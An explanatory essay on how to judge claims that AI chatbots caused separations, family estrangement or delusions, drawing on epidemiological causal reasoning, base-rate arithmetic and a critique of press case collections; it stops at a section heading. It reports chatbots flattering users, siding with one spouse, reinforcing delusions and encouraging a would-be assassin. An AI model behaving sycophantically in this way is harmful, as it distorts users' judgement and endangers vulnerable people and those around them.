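# Did the Chatbot Cause It? Judging Claims That AI Led to Breakups, Estrangement and Delusions

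## What would it mean for a chatbot to have caused a breakup or a delusion?

Hundreds of millions of people use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, some for advice about their marriages, families and state of mind. Since about 2025, a number of users and relatives have blamed these conversations for separations, family estrangements and delusions, which are false beliefs that a person holds despite all evidence against them. The press calls the delusional cases "AI psychosis" (psychosis is the medical term for losing touch with reality). This is not a formal diagnosis, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*, an interview with the psychiatrist John Torous. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training at the University of California, San Francisco, objects to the phrase because it implies that AI directly causes psychosis, which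 may not be true. "AI-associated delusions" is a safer term for delusions that arise or worsen alongside chatbot use, whatever the cause.

It is reasonable to suspect that chatbots cause harm. They are often sycophantic, meaning they tend to affirm a user's views and conduct whether or not these deserve it. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) note that the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard suggested in 2023 that conversations with chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. But people use the word "cause" loosely, and it has to be defined before anyone can test whether chatbots cause harm.

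Nora and Felix, an invented couple, married eleven years ago and have quarrelled about money for the last three. In January, Nora starts describing each day's quarrel to a chatbot after Felix goes to bed. The replies are warm and nearly always support her side, and by March they include phrases she had never used, such as "emotional neglect". In June she moves out. Felix finds the conversations and concludes that the chatbot ended his marriage. Nora thinks the marriage was over well before January and that the chatbot only helped her say so.

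### The June that did not happen

Felix and Nora could agree on every event of that half-year and still disagree about the cause, because their dispute is about a different half-year, one in which Nora never opened the app. This is the counterfactual: what would have happened to the same person had the chatbot been absent or had behaved differently. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, gives the definition that epidemiologists use. Let Y be the outcome for one person i, let t be the condition that the person actually met, and let c be the condition chosen for comparison. Then t had a causal effect on that person, compared with c, if

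Y(i, t) ≠ Y(i, c).

Let Y be 1 if Nora has left by the end of June and 0 if she has not. She used the chatbot and left, so her outcome with it is 1. Felix believes her outcome without it would have been 0, and Nora believes it would still have been 1. Nobody can observe that second outcome, because a person lives through only one of the two conditions. Höfler therefore describes causal inference as a problem of missing data.

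The date in the definition of Y matters. If Nora would have left by Christmas anyway, the chatbot caused the separation in June but not the end of the marriage. Sarma raises the same possibility for psychosis, that some patients might have had an episode anyway and the chatbot made it worse or brought it forward. Anyone who argues that "it would have happened anyway" therefore also needs to say when, and how badly.

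Felix's complaint is about individual causation, whether a chatbot caused the harm in one particular case. Researchers mostly study general causation, whether chatbots can cause a given harm in some people. American courts routinely make this distinction in cases about toxic substances, where they call the individual kind "specific causation" and have their own tests for it. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, explain it to judges with the example of smoking. In the 1950s Doll and Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer about ten times as often as non-smokers. That finding helped to establish that smoking causes the disease, but it did not show whose tumour came from cigarettes. Green and colleagues consider it "beyond the limits of epidemiology" to go from group results to a single plaintiff.

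A single proven case would settle general causation, since it would show that chatbots can break up couples. But even solid proof that they break up some couples would not show whether one broke up Nora and Felix. A null result would not settle their case either. Höfler notes that researchers can usually estimate only average effects, and averages can hide differences between couples. If, among 1,000 couples, nightly chatbot advice separated 20 who would have stayed together and kept together 20 who would have parted, the separation rate would be the same as without chatbots. Yet 20 people in Felix's position would be right that the chatbot caused their breakup.

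### Compared with what?

The definition lets the investigator choose the comparison, c, and the choice changes the effect. In Höfler's example, researchers who test a new drug against a placebo measure a different effect from researchers who test it against an existing drug. Neither group is mistaken, but a reader would be wrong to treat their results as the same effect. People arguing about chatbots shift between at least three comparisons.

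Felix compares the chatbot with no chatbot. A comparison with a less sycophantic chatbot would be more useful to an engineer deciding how the next version should talk, or to a regulator thinking of restricting how it talks. There is some reason to expect the two chatbots to have different effects. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, a 2026 article on health, cites research in which flattering replies made users surer of their own beliefs and less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts. Anyone who wants to know whether the arrival of chatbots has made marriages less stable should compare the chatbot with what people would have used instead, which for Nora might be her sister, a forum for unhappy wives or a search engine.

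The answer can differ for the same woman depending on what the chatbot is compared with. Suppose Nora would have stayed with Felix through the summer if she'd had nobody to confide in. A blunter chatbot would have prompted her to consider his side, and she would have proposed counselling and stayed. Her sister, who never liked Felix, would have got her to move out by April. Then the chatbot caused the June separation compared with no confidant or a blunter chatbot, but delayed it by two months compared with her sister. Someone could report only one of these results without lying, and the headline could be either "the chatbot caused it" or "the chatbot made no difference".

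"No chatbot" is also a vague condition, because it doesn't specify how Nora would have spent those hours instead. If she would have slept, the comparison includes the effect of several months of better sleep, and part of what Felix blames on the replies may come from her staying up late.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that people in the early stages of a first psychotic episode often enter queries related to their delusions into search engines. A chatbot can take the search engine's place, so without one, such a person may have spent a troubling night searching instead. That weakens the case against chatbots but doesn't refute it. Augustin and colleagues point out that human listeners tire, get irritated or withdraw, whereas a chatbot can go on elaborating a worrying idea indefinitely. They mention a press report of a 47-year-old man with no previous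 mental illness who spent more than 300 hours in conversation with a chatbot. A search engine can't sustain a conversation like that either. Some of the effect would probably have occurred with a substitute, but measuring how much takes more evidence than the fact that forums and search engines existed before chatbots.

### Why the order of events proves little

The chatbot came in January and the separation in June. A cause must precede its effect, so this order is consistent with Felix's view, but also with several others.

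Confounding occurs when a third factor drives both the chatbot use and the harm. In a breakup, that factor may be a marriage that was already failing. Unhappy spouses have more quarrels to describe to a chatbot, and they also leave more often, so people who ask chatbots for marital advice would separate at a high rate even if the replies had no influence. Age can confound claims about psychosis in the same way. The early stage of many schizophrenia-type illnesses falls in adolescence and early adulthood, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, notes that these are also the ages of heaviest generative AI use. Confounding can also hide harm. If the spouses who consult chatbots are the ones who still want to save the marriage, a simple comparison with other unhappy couples could make the chatbot look safer than it is.

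Sleep loss is hard to account for because it can be a confounder, part of the chatbot's effect, or, often, both. Torous lists it, along with social isolation and a family history of psychosis, among the factors that press reports of AI psychosis may leave out or fail to separate from the chatbot's effect. If Nora was already sleeping badly and opened the chatbot because she was awake, sleep loss is a confounder, and a researcher should adjust for it. If the chatbot kept her awake, sleep loss is part of how it affected her, and adjusting for it would remove a real effect from the result.

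Reverse causation is another possibility, in which the harm, or its early stage, leads to heavy chatbot use. Perhaps Nora decided to leave in December and spent the spring rehearsing how to tell Felix. Her heavy use would then result from the decision, but to a reader who didn't know about it, the transcripts would look as if the chatbot had talked her out of her marriage. Sarma describes one of his patients, who has bipolar disorder and takes a great many showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause, and long chatbot sessions may likewise be a symptom of a psychosis that has already begun.

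Selection bias arises because cases enter the sample for reasons related to chatbot use or to the outcome. Felix, who is angry, writes to a journalist who is collecting stories of marriages that chatbots ended. A man whose wife consulted a chatbot every night but stayed with him has no such story to send, and he may not know about the chatbot. Augustin and colleagues similarly point out that the known cases of delusion are those severe enough to reach a clinic or a newspaper, and that the number of heavy users who came to no harm is unknown.

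Clinics also see only some cases. Torous, who treats psychosis, had read the news and expected a wave of patients that never came. His experience is a useful check on the impression newspapers give, and some evidence that florid cases are uncommon. It is weaker evidence about people who avoid psychiatrists, and no evidence about couples like Nora and Felix, who would have no reason to visit him.

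### "The marriage was failing anyway"

Epidemiologists accept that an effect can have several causes. Kenneth Rothman's 1976 definition, which the primer *Educational note* reproduces, counts as a cause anything that starts or permits the events leading to an effect, "alone or in conjunction with other causes". Nora's friends might say that three years of quarrels ended the marriage and that it is silly to blame an app, but the quarrels and the app could both be causes.

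*The causal pie model* retells Rothman's example of a household lamp, which needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a grid and a power source to shine. The lamp goes out if any of the five is removed, so each is 100 per cent responsible for the light and the total is 500 per cent. Shares of causation therefore need not add up to 100 per cent, and the question of whether the chatbot was "30 per cent responsible" for a separation has no answer in this model.

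Suppose that Nora left in June because of the quarrels, her exhaustion, her sister's spare room and the chatbot's encouragement, and would have stayed if any one of these had been missing. The chatbot was then necessary in her case but not sufficient, since plenty of wives read similar replies and stay. Chatbots are not necessary for divorce or delusion in general, because both can arise in many ways that don't involve one. Tuberculosis differs in that every case requires the tuberculosis bacterium, as *Assessing causality in epidemiology* explains, though the bacterium alone is not enough to produce the disease.

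So the friends' objection succeeds only if the quarrels would have ended the marriage without the chatbot. The marriage being in trouble doesn't show this, because a small push may make the difference in a vulnerable marriage, or in a person with a family history of schizophrenia.

A backup cause complicates the judgment. Suppose the chatbot's encouragement did move Nora to pack, but her sister was going to telephone the next day with the same advice and the same result. The chatbot is part of the explanation for the separation, yet without it the separation would have come just one day later. *Unraveling Causality*, a review of methods in epidemiology, distinguishes asking what would have happened otherwise from asking why something happened, and here the two questions have different answers. Felix may well want the explanation, but for anyone deciding whether to change or restrict the product,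 what would have happened otherwise generally matters more.

### Four roles in a psychotic episode

In a 2026 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous sort the psychiatric cases by the role the chatbot plays. The table lists their four roles and the counterfactual claim each seems to imply.

| Role | What the chatbot does | What the role implies about the same person without the chatbot |
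|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off psychotic symptoms in someone previously healthy | No episode, or none at that time |
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms | An episode, but a milder one |
| Co-author | Builds a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | Perhaps an episode, but with a different story and perhaps without the dangerous act |
| Object | Is what the delusion is about | Nothing in particular; the illness may be the same with another object |

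The strongest causal claim is that the chatbot was a catalyst, which Torous calls "very hard to prove", especially from press reports. An investigator would have to show that a person with no history of psychosis was not about to develop it anyway, and every first episode happens to someone with no history. Torous is comfortable saying that chatbots very rarely play this role. Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but adds that "we don't know for sure". Augustin and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that no reported case had established that talking to a chatbot caused a person's delusions.

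Calling a chatbot an amplifier means claiming that it made an existing problem worse. Torous describes a patient who manages a known illness well until a chatbot keeps them up all night with a make-believe romance, after which they sleep less and see fewer people. The harm comes from lost sleep and isolation, and could occur even if the chatbot never endorsed a false belief. In other amplifier cases, the chatbot causes harm by endorsing false beliefs. Making chatbots less sycophantic would help in those cases but might do nothing for Torous's patient.

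In co-authorship, the claim is that the chatbot helped shape the story and what the person does because of it. Torous's example is a British teenager who got into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. Court records showed that a chatbot had reinforced his statement that he was an assassin and supported his move from idea to action. Without the chatbot, he might still have been ill but not have gone to the castle.

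A chatbot can be the object of a delusion without having caused it. Torous imagines someone in the early stages of schizophrenia who comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. He says this person would probably go on to develop schizophrenia even without the chatbot. Delusions have long featured the technology of their time. People have believed that the radio or television was addressing them, and *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, a 2026 review, describes patients who had the impression that their phones or social media platforms were reading their thoughts. AI can also enter a delusion without any conversation. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) found 28 patients whose delusions featured AI although their records documented no chatbot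 use.

But a chatbot, unlike a television, can reply. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a commentary that treats these cases as a familiar illness in a modern form, concedes that the interactivity of chatbots makes collusion with a delusion easier. If a patient who has a delusion about a chatbot asks it whether it is divine and it plays along, its answer can strengthen the delusion.

Putting a patient under one of these headings is a judgement, and does not by itself show what would have happened without the chatbot. Bergson and colleagues used clinical notes to classify 18 of 28 patients as amplifier cases. A note that records symptoms, then chatbot use, then worse symptoms is consistent with the chatbot amplifying the illness, but also with the illness getting worse on its own.

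Flathers, Roux and Torous designed the roles for psychosis, but all except the object role transfer reasonably well to Nora and Felix. The chatbot looks like an amplifier of their existing quarrels, and perhaps a co-author of the story of neglect that Nora now tells about her marriage. If she had fallen in love with the chatbot and left Felix for it, the chatbot would have been the object of her attachment and probably also a cause of the breakup.

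### A separation is not always a harm

Even if Felix is right that Nora would have stayed without the chatbot, it may not have harmed her. Harming someone usually means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so judging harm requires a second comparison, between her life after June and the life she would have had in the marriage. The chatbot would have caused the breakup either way, but it helped her considerably if Felix had been reading her messages and controlling her bank account, and may have left her much worse off if he was a tired man who was bad at talking about money.

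The answer can also differ from person to person. Nora may be better off, Felix worse off, and their children better off in some respects and worse off in others. Likewise, a parent who calls an estrangement a catastrophe and an adult child who calls it an escape may both be right about their own lives. Delusions are simpler, since few people benefit from losing touch with reality, though it is hard to say whether an episode that brings a patient into treatment a year earlier leaves them worse off overall.

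A count of breakups also misses harm to couples who stay together. A chatbot could reassure a woman enough that she stays with a violent husband, or give a couple more hurtful things to say in quarrels that go on for another twenty years.

### Why these cases resist study

Höfler's definition supposes a fixed moment at which a person meets one condition or the other, as when a patient takes the first pill. Nora used the chatbot on some 150 evenings. What she typed depended on that day's quarrel, the reply affected how she spoke to Felix at breakfast, and breakfast affected the next quarrel. By March her chatbot use was partly a result of the state of the marriage and partly an influence on it. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, similarly describe how constant feedback from a chatbot may interact with existing vulnerabilities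 in psychosis, and they expressly decline to make causal claims.

A separate difficulty is that more than one person is involved, while standard methods assume that one person's outcome does not depend on what another person received. Höfler's counterexample is influenza, where vaccinating some people protects others. Marriage also breaks the assumption, because Felix never used the chatbot and yet his marriage ended. Felix also has a motive to blame the chatbot before his own conduct, and Nora has a motive to present the decision as entirely hers. The transcripts do not settle the matter, because they contain her account of the quarrels but not his.

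Physical evidence can occasionally settle what caused a single event. Höfler gives the case of a bullet in a body that ballistics experts can match to a particular gun, though even then an autopsy has to rule out that the victim's heart failed at the moment of the shot. Breakups and delusions leave no such physical evidence, and no blood test or scan distinguishes a delusion that a chatbot set off from one that would have come regardless. Augustin and colleagues add that most reported cases include no structured psychiatric assessment or long-term follow-up, so it is often unclear whether the person had a new psychosis, a flare-up of an earlier, undiagnosed one, or strange beliefs that fell short of illness.

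Couples separated, families fell out and people became psychotic long before chatbots existed. Chatbots now have hundreds of millions of users, some of whom are in failing marriages or close to a first psychotic episode. Many breakups, estrangements and psychotic episodes would therefore follow chatbot use even if no chatbot had ever influenced anyone.

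## How many of these events would happen to chatbot users anyway?

Multiplying three numbers gives a first estimate:

expected cases = users × yearly base rate × length of the window in years

The base rate is how often an event occurs in a population over a period, whatever its cause. For first episodes of psychosis, Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies of people aged 18 to 64 and arrived at 26.6 per 100,000 a year. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Over one year, then,

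1,200,000,000 × 26.6/100,000 × 1 ≈ 319,000.

If ChatGPT had no influence on anyone's mind, about 319,000 of its weekly users would still become psychotic for the first time each year, or roughly 870 a day. Most of them would probably have used it in the week they fell ill, so a worried relative who looked at their phones would find the conversations.

### Users, window and rate

The 1.2 billion may include some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 usage study. OpenAI identified logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so it could count someone twice if they have two accounts or clear their cookies. If a quarter of the 1.2 billion were duplicates, the remaining 900 million people would have 225,000 first episodes a year at a rounded rate of 25 per 100,000.

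ChatGPT's rapid growth affects the estimate. Radar Digital, citing the same study, reports more than 700 million weekly users at the end of July 2025. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news report, gives more than 900 million in February 2026. By that September, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion. Applying the September figure to all fourteen months gives 1.4 billion person-years (one person-year is one person followed for one year) and 372,000 expected first episodes. If growth was steady between those dates, the total is about 1.08 billion person-years, and the estimate falls to 287,000.

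The rate is the least certain input. The pooled figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 22.0 to 31.7 per 100,000, but 79 per cent of the studies that Jongsma and colleagues found came from Europe, and the team emphasised the variation between places more than the average. *The incidence of non-affective psychotic disorders in low and middle-income countries* reports rates for all psychotic disorders from 15.8 per 100,000 in São Paulo to 45.9 in Chengalpattu, India. Among 1.2 billion users, those rates would give 190,000 and 551,000 first episodes a year.

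Age also affects the estimate. *Changes in Incident Schizophrenia Diagnoses Associated With Cannabis Use Disorder* (Myran, Pugliese and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Ontario, Canada, from late 2018 to 2022, health records showed a first schizophrenia diagnosis each year for about 147 in every 100,000 men aged 19 to 24, compared with 36 among men aged 45 to 65. If ChatGPT's users are younger than adults in general, 319,000 is probably too low.

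All these figures are for new episodes, whereas OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week can include people who have been ill for years.

### What a few hundred cases can prove

Suppose journalists and support groups had found 500 people whose first psychotic episode followed long conversations with ChatGPT. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the 319,000 who would fall ill anyway, so all 500 cases could be coincidences. But ChatGPT might also have caused all of them, and thousands more that nobody reported, so the count alone can't show whether chatbots cause psychosis.

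Evidence of an effect would be more first episodes among users than the base rate predicts. Finding it requires a count of all first episodes among users, including those in which nobody suspected the chatbot, and a precise figure for the expected number. Random variation in a count of 319,000 is only about a thousand either way, but uncertainty about the base rate is a much bigger problem. Even within the confidence interval that Jongsma and colleagues report, the expected number could be anywhere from 264,000 to 380,000, which is too wide a range to detect 10,000 extra cases.

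### Divorce

The same multiplication works for divorce. The US National Center for Health Statistics put the American rate at 2.4 divorces per 1,000 people in 2022. Every divorce involves two people, so about 4.8 in every 1,000 became divorced that year. The American rate surely doesn't hold for all 1.2 billion users, but if it did, about 5.8 million of them would divorce in a year even if chatbots caused no divorces.

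The official rate is a poor guide to Nora and Felix because it divides by the whole population, including children and people who never married, and most of the couples it covers haven't spent three years quarrelling about money. Felix would need the rate for marriages like his. If one in ten such marriages ended each year, about 5,000 of every 100,000 wives in Nora's position would leave between January and June, with or without an app. The rate of family estrangement is even harder to estimate, because no court or registry records when a son stops answering his mother's calls.

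### Heavy users

Most people use ChatGPT for tasks like finding a recipe or getting help with a spreadsheet, which nobody seriously suspects of causing psychosis. The concern is about people who talk to it for hours, and Torous, in his Harvard Gazette interview, likewise counts conversations of thousands of messages among the risk factors. The calculation should therefore cover only heavy users, which requires knowing how many there are and how likely they were to become psychotic anyway.

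We can't get the first figure from the number of subscribers. DoNews, citing Bloomberg, reports that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, but some of them may use it only to write code.

The second figure could be well above average. *The occurrence and nature of early signs of schizophrenia* followed 1,400 former patients of child and adolescent psychiatry for 12 to 28 years and estimated 17.1 first episodes per 10,000 person-years (171 per 100,000), more than six times the pooled rate for adults. The table shows the expected first episodes per year for three guesses at the number of heavy users, at both average risk and the risk of those former patients.

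| Heavy users (share of 1.2 billion) | At 26.6 per 100,000 | At 171 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million (0.1%) | 320 | 2,050 |
| 12 million (1%) | 3,190 | 20,500 |
| 60 million (5%) | 16,000 | 103,000 |

The largest of the six estimates is more than 300 times the smallest, and all six were calculated without assuming that chatbots have any effect. If heavy users had 2,000 first episodes in a year, an observer could call that a sixfold excess or a reassuringly low number, depending on which estimate they compared it with.

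Reverse causation can also produce an excess. Suppose that 5 per cent of the 319,000 people about to fall ill start talking to ChatGPT all night as an early symptom. The heavy users would then include about 16,000 people who are about to have a first episode of psychosis. If there are 12 million other heavy users at average risk, the group as a whole will have about six times the ordinary rate of first episodes, although the chatbot caused none of them. An excess is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that chatbots cause additional episodes.

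### Would anyone have noticed a rise?

In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue that if chatbots could induce psychosis in people who were previously well, "we might expect to see significantly higher rates of clinical incidents", given how many people use them. They suggest instead that chatbots can set off or worsen existing problems, and that vulnerable people may seek out more intense conversations to begin with. They word the argument about rates cautiously and give no incidence figures. Torous makes a similar argument from the fact that his clinic never saw a wave of patients.

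This is a good argument against a large effect on ordinary users. If a third of a country's adults used chatbots and doing so doubled their risk, the national rate would rise by a third, from 26.6 to 35.5 per 100,000, and psychiatrists would notice the increase.

An effect confined to heavy users is another matter. Let h be the share of the population who are heavy users, and let m be the factor by which chatbots multiply their risk. If heavy users started at average risk, then

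rise in the national rate = h × (m − 1).

A country of 50 million adults would normally have 13,300 first episodes a year. If one per cent of these adults, 500,000 people, are heavy chatbot users, 133 of them would fall ill anyway. If chatbots double their risk, 266 would fall ill and the national total would rise to 13,433. A clinic that used to see 100 new patients a year would now see 101.

| Heavy users in the population | Risk multiplied by | Rise in national rate | New rate per 100,000 |
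|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% | 26.6 |
| 1% | 2 | 1% | 26.9 |
| 1% | 5 | 4% | 27.7 |
| 5% | 5 | 20% | 31.9 |

National statistics would probably miss the first two. *Changes in psychiatric disorder incidence patterns during the COVID-19 pandemic in Korea* used nationwide insurance data to compare diagnoses during the pandemic with the number expected without it. For schizophrenia and related disorders, the change was 0.3 per cent, with a confidence interval from −3.9 to 4.5. At that precision, if chatbots raised the risk for 1 per cent of the population, they would have to multiply it by more than five for the overall rise to be distinguishable from no change. Yet doubling the risk for 12 million heavy users worldwide would add about 3,200 first episodes of psychosis a year, and this could happen without a visible change in any country's figures.

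The effect would be easier to see if heavy users were already at high risk. If they were as prone to psychosis as the former child psychiatric patients, doubling their risk would raise the same country's national rate by 6.4 per cent. Data as good as Korea's could detect that increase.

### Rates that move for other reasons

Detecting a rise caused by chatbots also requires knowing how psychosis rates would have changed without them, and those rates are not steady. *Change in incidence rates for psychosis in different ethnic groups* reports that the rate in south-east London rose from 49.4 to 63.1 per 100,000 over about ten years ending in 2012. The pandemic then disrupted the figures for the years just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on mental health and addictions-related visits* cites increases in Ontario of 9 per cent in adult hospital admissions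 for psychotic disorders and 66 per cent in adolescent admissions for psychosis. Comparing 2025 with 2021 could make chatbots look harmless only because the 2021 figures were so high.

Psychosis has become more common among young people in Ontario. HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* (2026) describes a study of 12.2 million people in which the yearly rate rose by 60 per cent at ages 14 to 20 between 1997 and 2023, while it held steady or fell at ages 21 to 50. Chatbots do not explain this rise. The University of Ottawa, where one of the authors works, reports that the number of people with a diagnosis by age 20 was 74.1 per cent higher for those born in 1990–1994 than for those born in 1975–1979. Everyone in the later group had turned 20 by the end of 2014, eight years before ChatGPT came out. The data also stop in 2023, when ChatGPT was a year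 old, so they contain little evidence about its effects.

Ontario's experience with cannabis is a warning against reading too much into a flat rate. The province's rules on cannabis loosened from late 2015, and recreational use became legal in 2018. Myran and colleagues found 53.5 new schizophrenia diagnoses per 100,000 people a year before these changes and 53.3 after legalization. Over the same time, the share of new cases associated with cannabis use disorder rose from 3.7 to 10.3 per cent. They calculated this share as

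p × (HR − 1)/HR,

where p is the proportion of new patients who had recently needed hospital care for cannabis problems, and HR is how many times the usual rate of schizophrenia such people had, after adjustment for other differences. The result is a share of cases *caused* by cannabis only if the association is causal and the adjustment caught every confounder, and the researchers themselves doubt that the true figure is as high as 10 per cent.

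Myran and colleagues give three possible reasons why the total stayed flat. Doctors may have grown reluctant to diagnose schizophrenia in drug users and recorded an unspecified psychosis instead, a category that rose from 33.9 to 54.3 per 100,000. Hospitals may have become better at recording cannabis problems. Or cannabis may have only a small effect, with genes and environment explaining much of the association. Within the flat total, the rate rose from 52.5 to 68.7 among women aged 19 to 24 and fell from 49.2 to 35.6 among women aged 45 to 65. Studies of chatbots would therefore do better to examine young adults separately, and to allow time for an effect to appear. Myran and colleagues expected a delay of several years, because people have to take up the drug, fall ill and then get a diagnosis. ChatGPT did not reach 900 million weekly users until early 2026.

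A chatbot could worsen an illness that was coming anyway or bring it forward, which is the kind of harm Sarma had in mind. Neither effect would show up as a lasting rise in first episodes, because a more severe episode still counts as one, and an episode that comes in 2026 instead of 2028 only moves a case from one year to another. Nielsen and Osler's argument doesn't address either possibility, and they don't claim that it does, but it would be a serious mistake to conclude from flat rates that chatbots are safe for people with schizophrenia.

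A small effect would be even harder to see in divorce figures. If nightly chatbot advice doubled the risk of divorce for 1 per cent of American couples, the national rate would rise from 2.4 to 2.424 per 1,000, and the figure published to one decimal place would still be 2.4. That figure will not include Nora and Felix until a court dissolves their marriage, and it will never include them if they separate without divorcing.

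## What can cases collected by journalists and support groups show?

An effect too small to show up in national statistics can still ruin lives, and some of the people affected talk to reporters. Most of what the public has heard about chatbots and breakups comes from them. Their stories include details that divorce rates lack, such as what the chatbot replied and what the spouse did next.

### Whom did the reporters hear?

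In 2025, the magazine Futurism published a widely repeated collection of breakup stories. For *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages as Spouses Use AI to Attack Their Partners*, Harrison Dupré interviewed more than a dozen people who said chatbots had played a key role in ending their marriages or long relationships. The article also invited readers whose lives an AI system had affected to send in their stories, a common way for reporters to find more cases.

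Harrison Dupré reviewed chat logs, messages between spouses, social media posts and court records, and she obtained a recording from a moving car. In the recording, a woman asks ChatGPT's voice mode leading questions about her marriage while her wife and their two small children listen. After the wife asks not to fight in front of the children, the chatbot accuses her of "avoidance through boundaries".

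The recording is good evidence of how the chatbot behaved but much weaker evidence of what caused the divorce, because the marriage had been in trouble for months and the wife had recently asked for a separation. The evidence of cause is also weak in another case, which involved an arrest. A man said that his wife had managed her bipolar disorder well for years, until she began talking to ChatGPT late into the night, stopped sleeping and stopped taking her medication. One evening she shoved him into a door, and the police arrested her. Court records confirmed details of the arrest. But only the husband's account supports the claims that she was well beforehand and that she began using the chatbot before she stopped sleeping and taking her medication.

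Harrison Dupré includes no interviews with the spouses her interviewees blame, and she doesn't say whether she approached them. Nearly all the interviewees were in the middle of a divorce, often with a bitter custody battle. Several said that their spouses, after long sessions with ChatGPT, had accused them of abuse, which they deny. She acknowledges that some of the relationships may have been bad and the chatbot's advice sound. If even one of those accusations is true, her collection of marriages destroyed by AI includes one in which a chatbot helped someone leave an abuser. She kept everyone anonymous because of the litigation and for privacy, which is reasonable but prevents anyone else from asking the other spouses for their accounts.

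The New York Times quoted the chatbot's user in a case it reported in June 2025. Information for Practice's *They asked an A.I. chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* reproduces a passage about Allyson, who spent many hours a day using ChatGPT to talk to what she felt were nonphysical beings. She came to see one of them, Kael, as her true partner instead of her husband, Andrew. Allyson conceded that she sounded like a "nut job" but said she was not crazy, and mentioned her master's degree in social work. eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* adds that her belief reportedly led to a violent altercation with Andrew, and that the two were divorcing. Readers can at least see what is in dispute, since Allyson acknowledges the long hours and her attachment to Kael and denies only that she is ill.

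The Times continued to collect cases, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that it had found almost 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, so their account of the company is well sourced, but they do not explain how the Times found or verified the cases. Even if ChatGPT caused no crises, far more than 50 of its users would have one by coincidence.

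Reporters tend to publish while a crisis is fresh, and later events can change the causal story. FlowingData's *Falling out of love with a chatbot* (2025) quotes a Times follow-up on Ayrin, a married woman who had fallen in love with a ChatGPT persona. By the end of March she was barely using the chatbot and had developed feelings for a new friend, a man. Without those details, her request for a divorce would suggest that the chatbot had broken up the marriage as a rival to her husband. It may still have contributed in a different way, because the man also had an AI partner and that shared interest may have brought them together. An article written a few months earlier could not have reported this.

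### Counting articles instead of people

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) examines how news outlets report such cases. It covers 71 articles about 36 cases, found through a Google News search and published between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 reported suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospital admission. The main evidence was chat logs or screenshots in 34 of 61 articles, family testimony in 8, a lawsuit or complaint in 7, and police or medical documents in only one.

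The 61 "cases" in the paper's abstract are articles, which affects the percentages. Suppose reporters write eleven articles about one teenager's suicide and one article each about nine adults who went to hospital. Suicide then makes up 55 per cent of the articles but 10 per cent of the cases. The 35 articles that Chung and colleagues counted could therefore describe far fewer than 35 deaths. Lawsuits probably add to the repetition, because one family's suit makes news when it is filed, when the company responds and when a judge rules. Of the 45 articles with an entry for legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit.

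The search terms also helped make suicide the most common outcome in the sample. They included "suicide", "self harm" and "psychosis" but not "divorce" or "breakup", so a marriage like Nora and Felix's could enter the sample only if one of them had also had a psychiatric crisis. These terms are reasonable for a study of psychiatric news, and Chung and colleagues say that their percentages describe reporting and not risk. The paper is therefore not evidence that chatbots lead to suicide more often than to any other outcome.

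Of 61 articles, 33 used "alleged" and only 5 used "caused", although Chung and colleagues had expected many to use causal language stronger than their evidence. "Caused" appeared in 2 of the 8 articles that relied on family testimony and 1 of the 34 that relied on chat logs, but these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. Omissions were more common than overstatement. Only 4 of the 71 articles explicitly noted an alternative explanation, and for 38 the coders could not tell whether the person had a history of mental illness.

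Headlines were less careful, and the coders judged 29 of the 71 alarmist. In *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions of Users…*, Harrison Dupré (2026) wrote that heavy chatbot use "can be linked to" severe outcomes, but the headline was that chatbots "Appear to Be Causing" psychological harm.

Claims also become more definite as other outlets repeat them. One husband in the Futurism collection said that he and his wife nearly split up in 2023, then had two very good years before she started discussing him with ChatGPT and the marriage fell apart in about four weeks. Red Hot Cyber (2025) said the wife had spent "months" talking to the chatbot. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Do not ask AI for marriage advice* replaced the two good years with a two-year rough patch. It also said that this was happening to more and more couples and that "the cause is"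 chatbots. Futurism had reported a man's belief about his own marriage, and the Examiner presented it as a fact about marriages in general. A reader of all three articles might think the evidence was growing, when all three rely on the same anonymous husband's account.

### 185 reports to a support group

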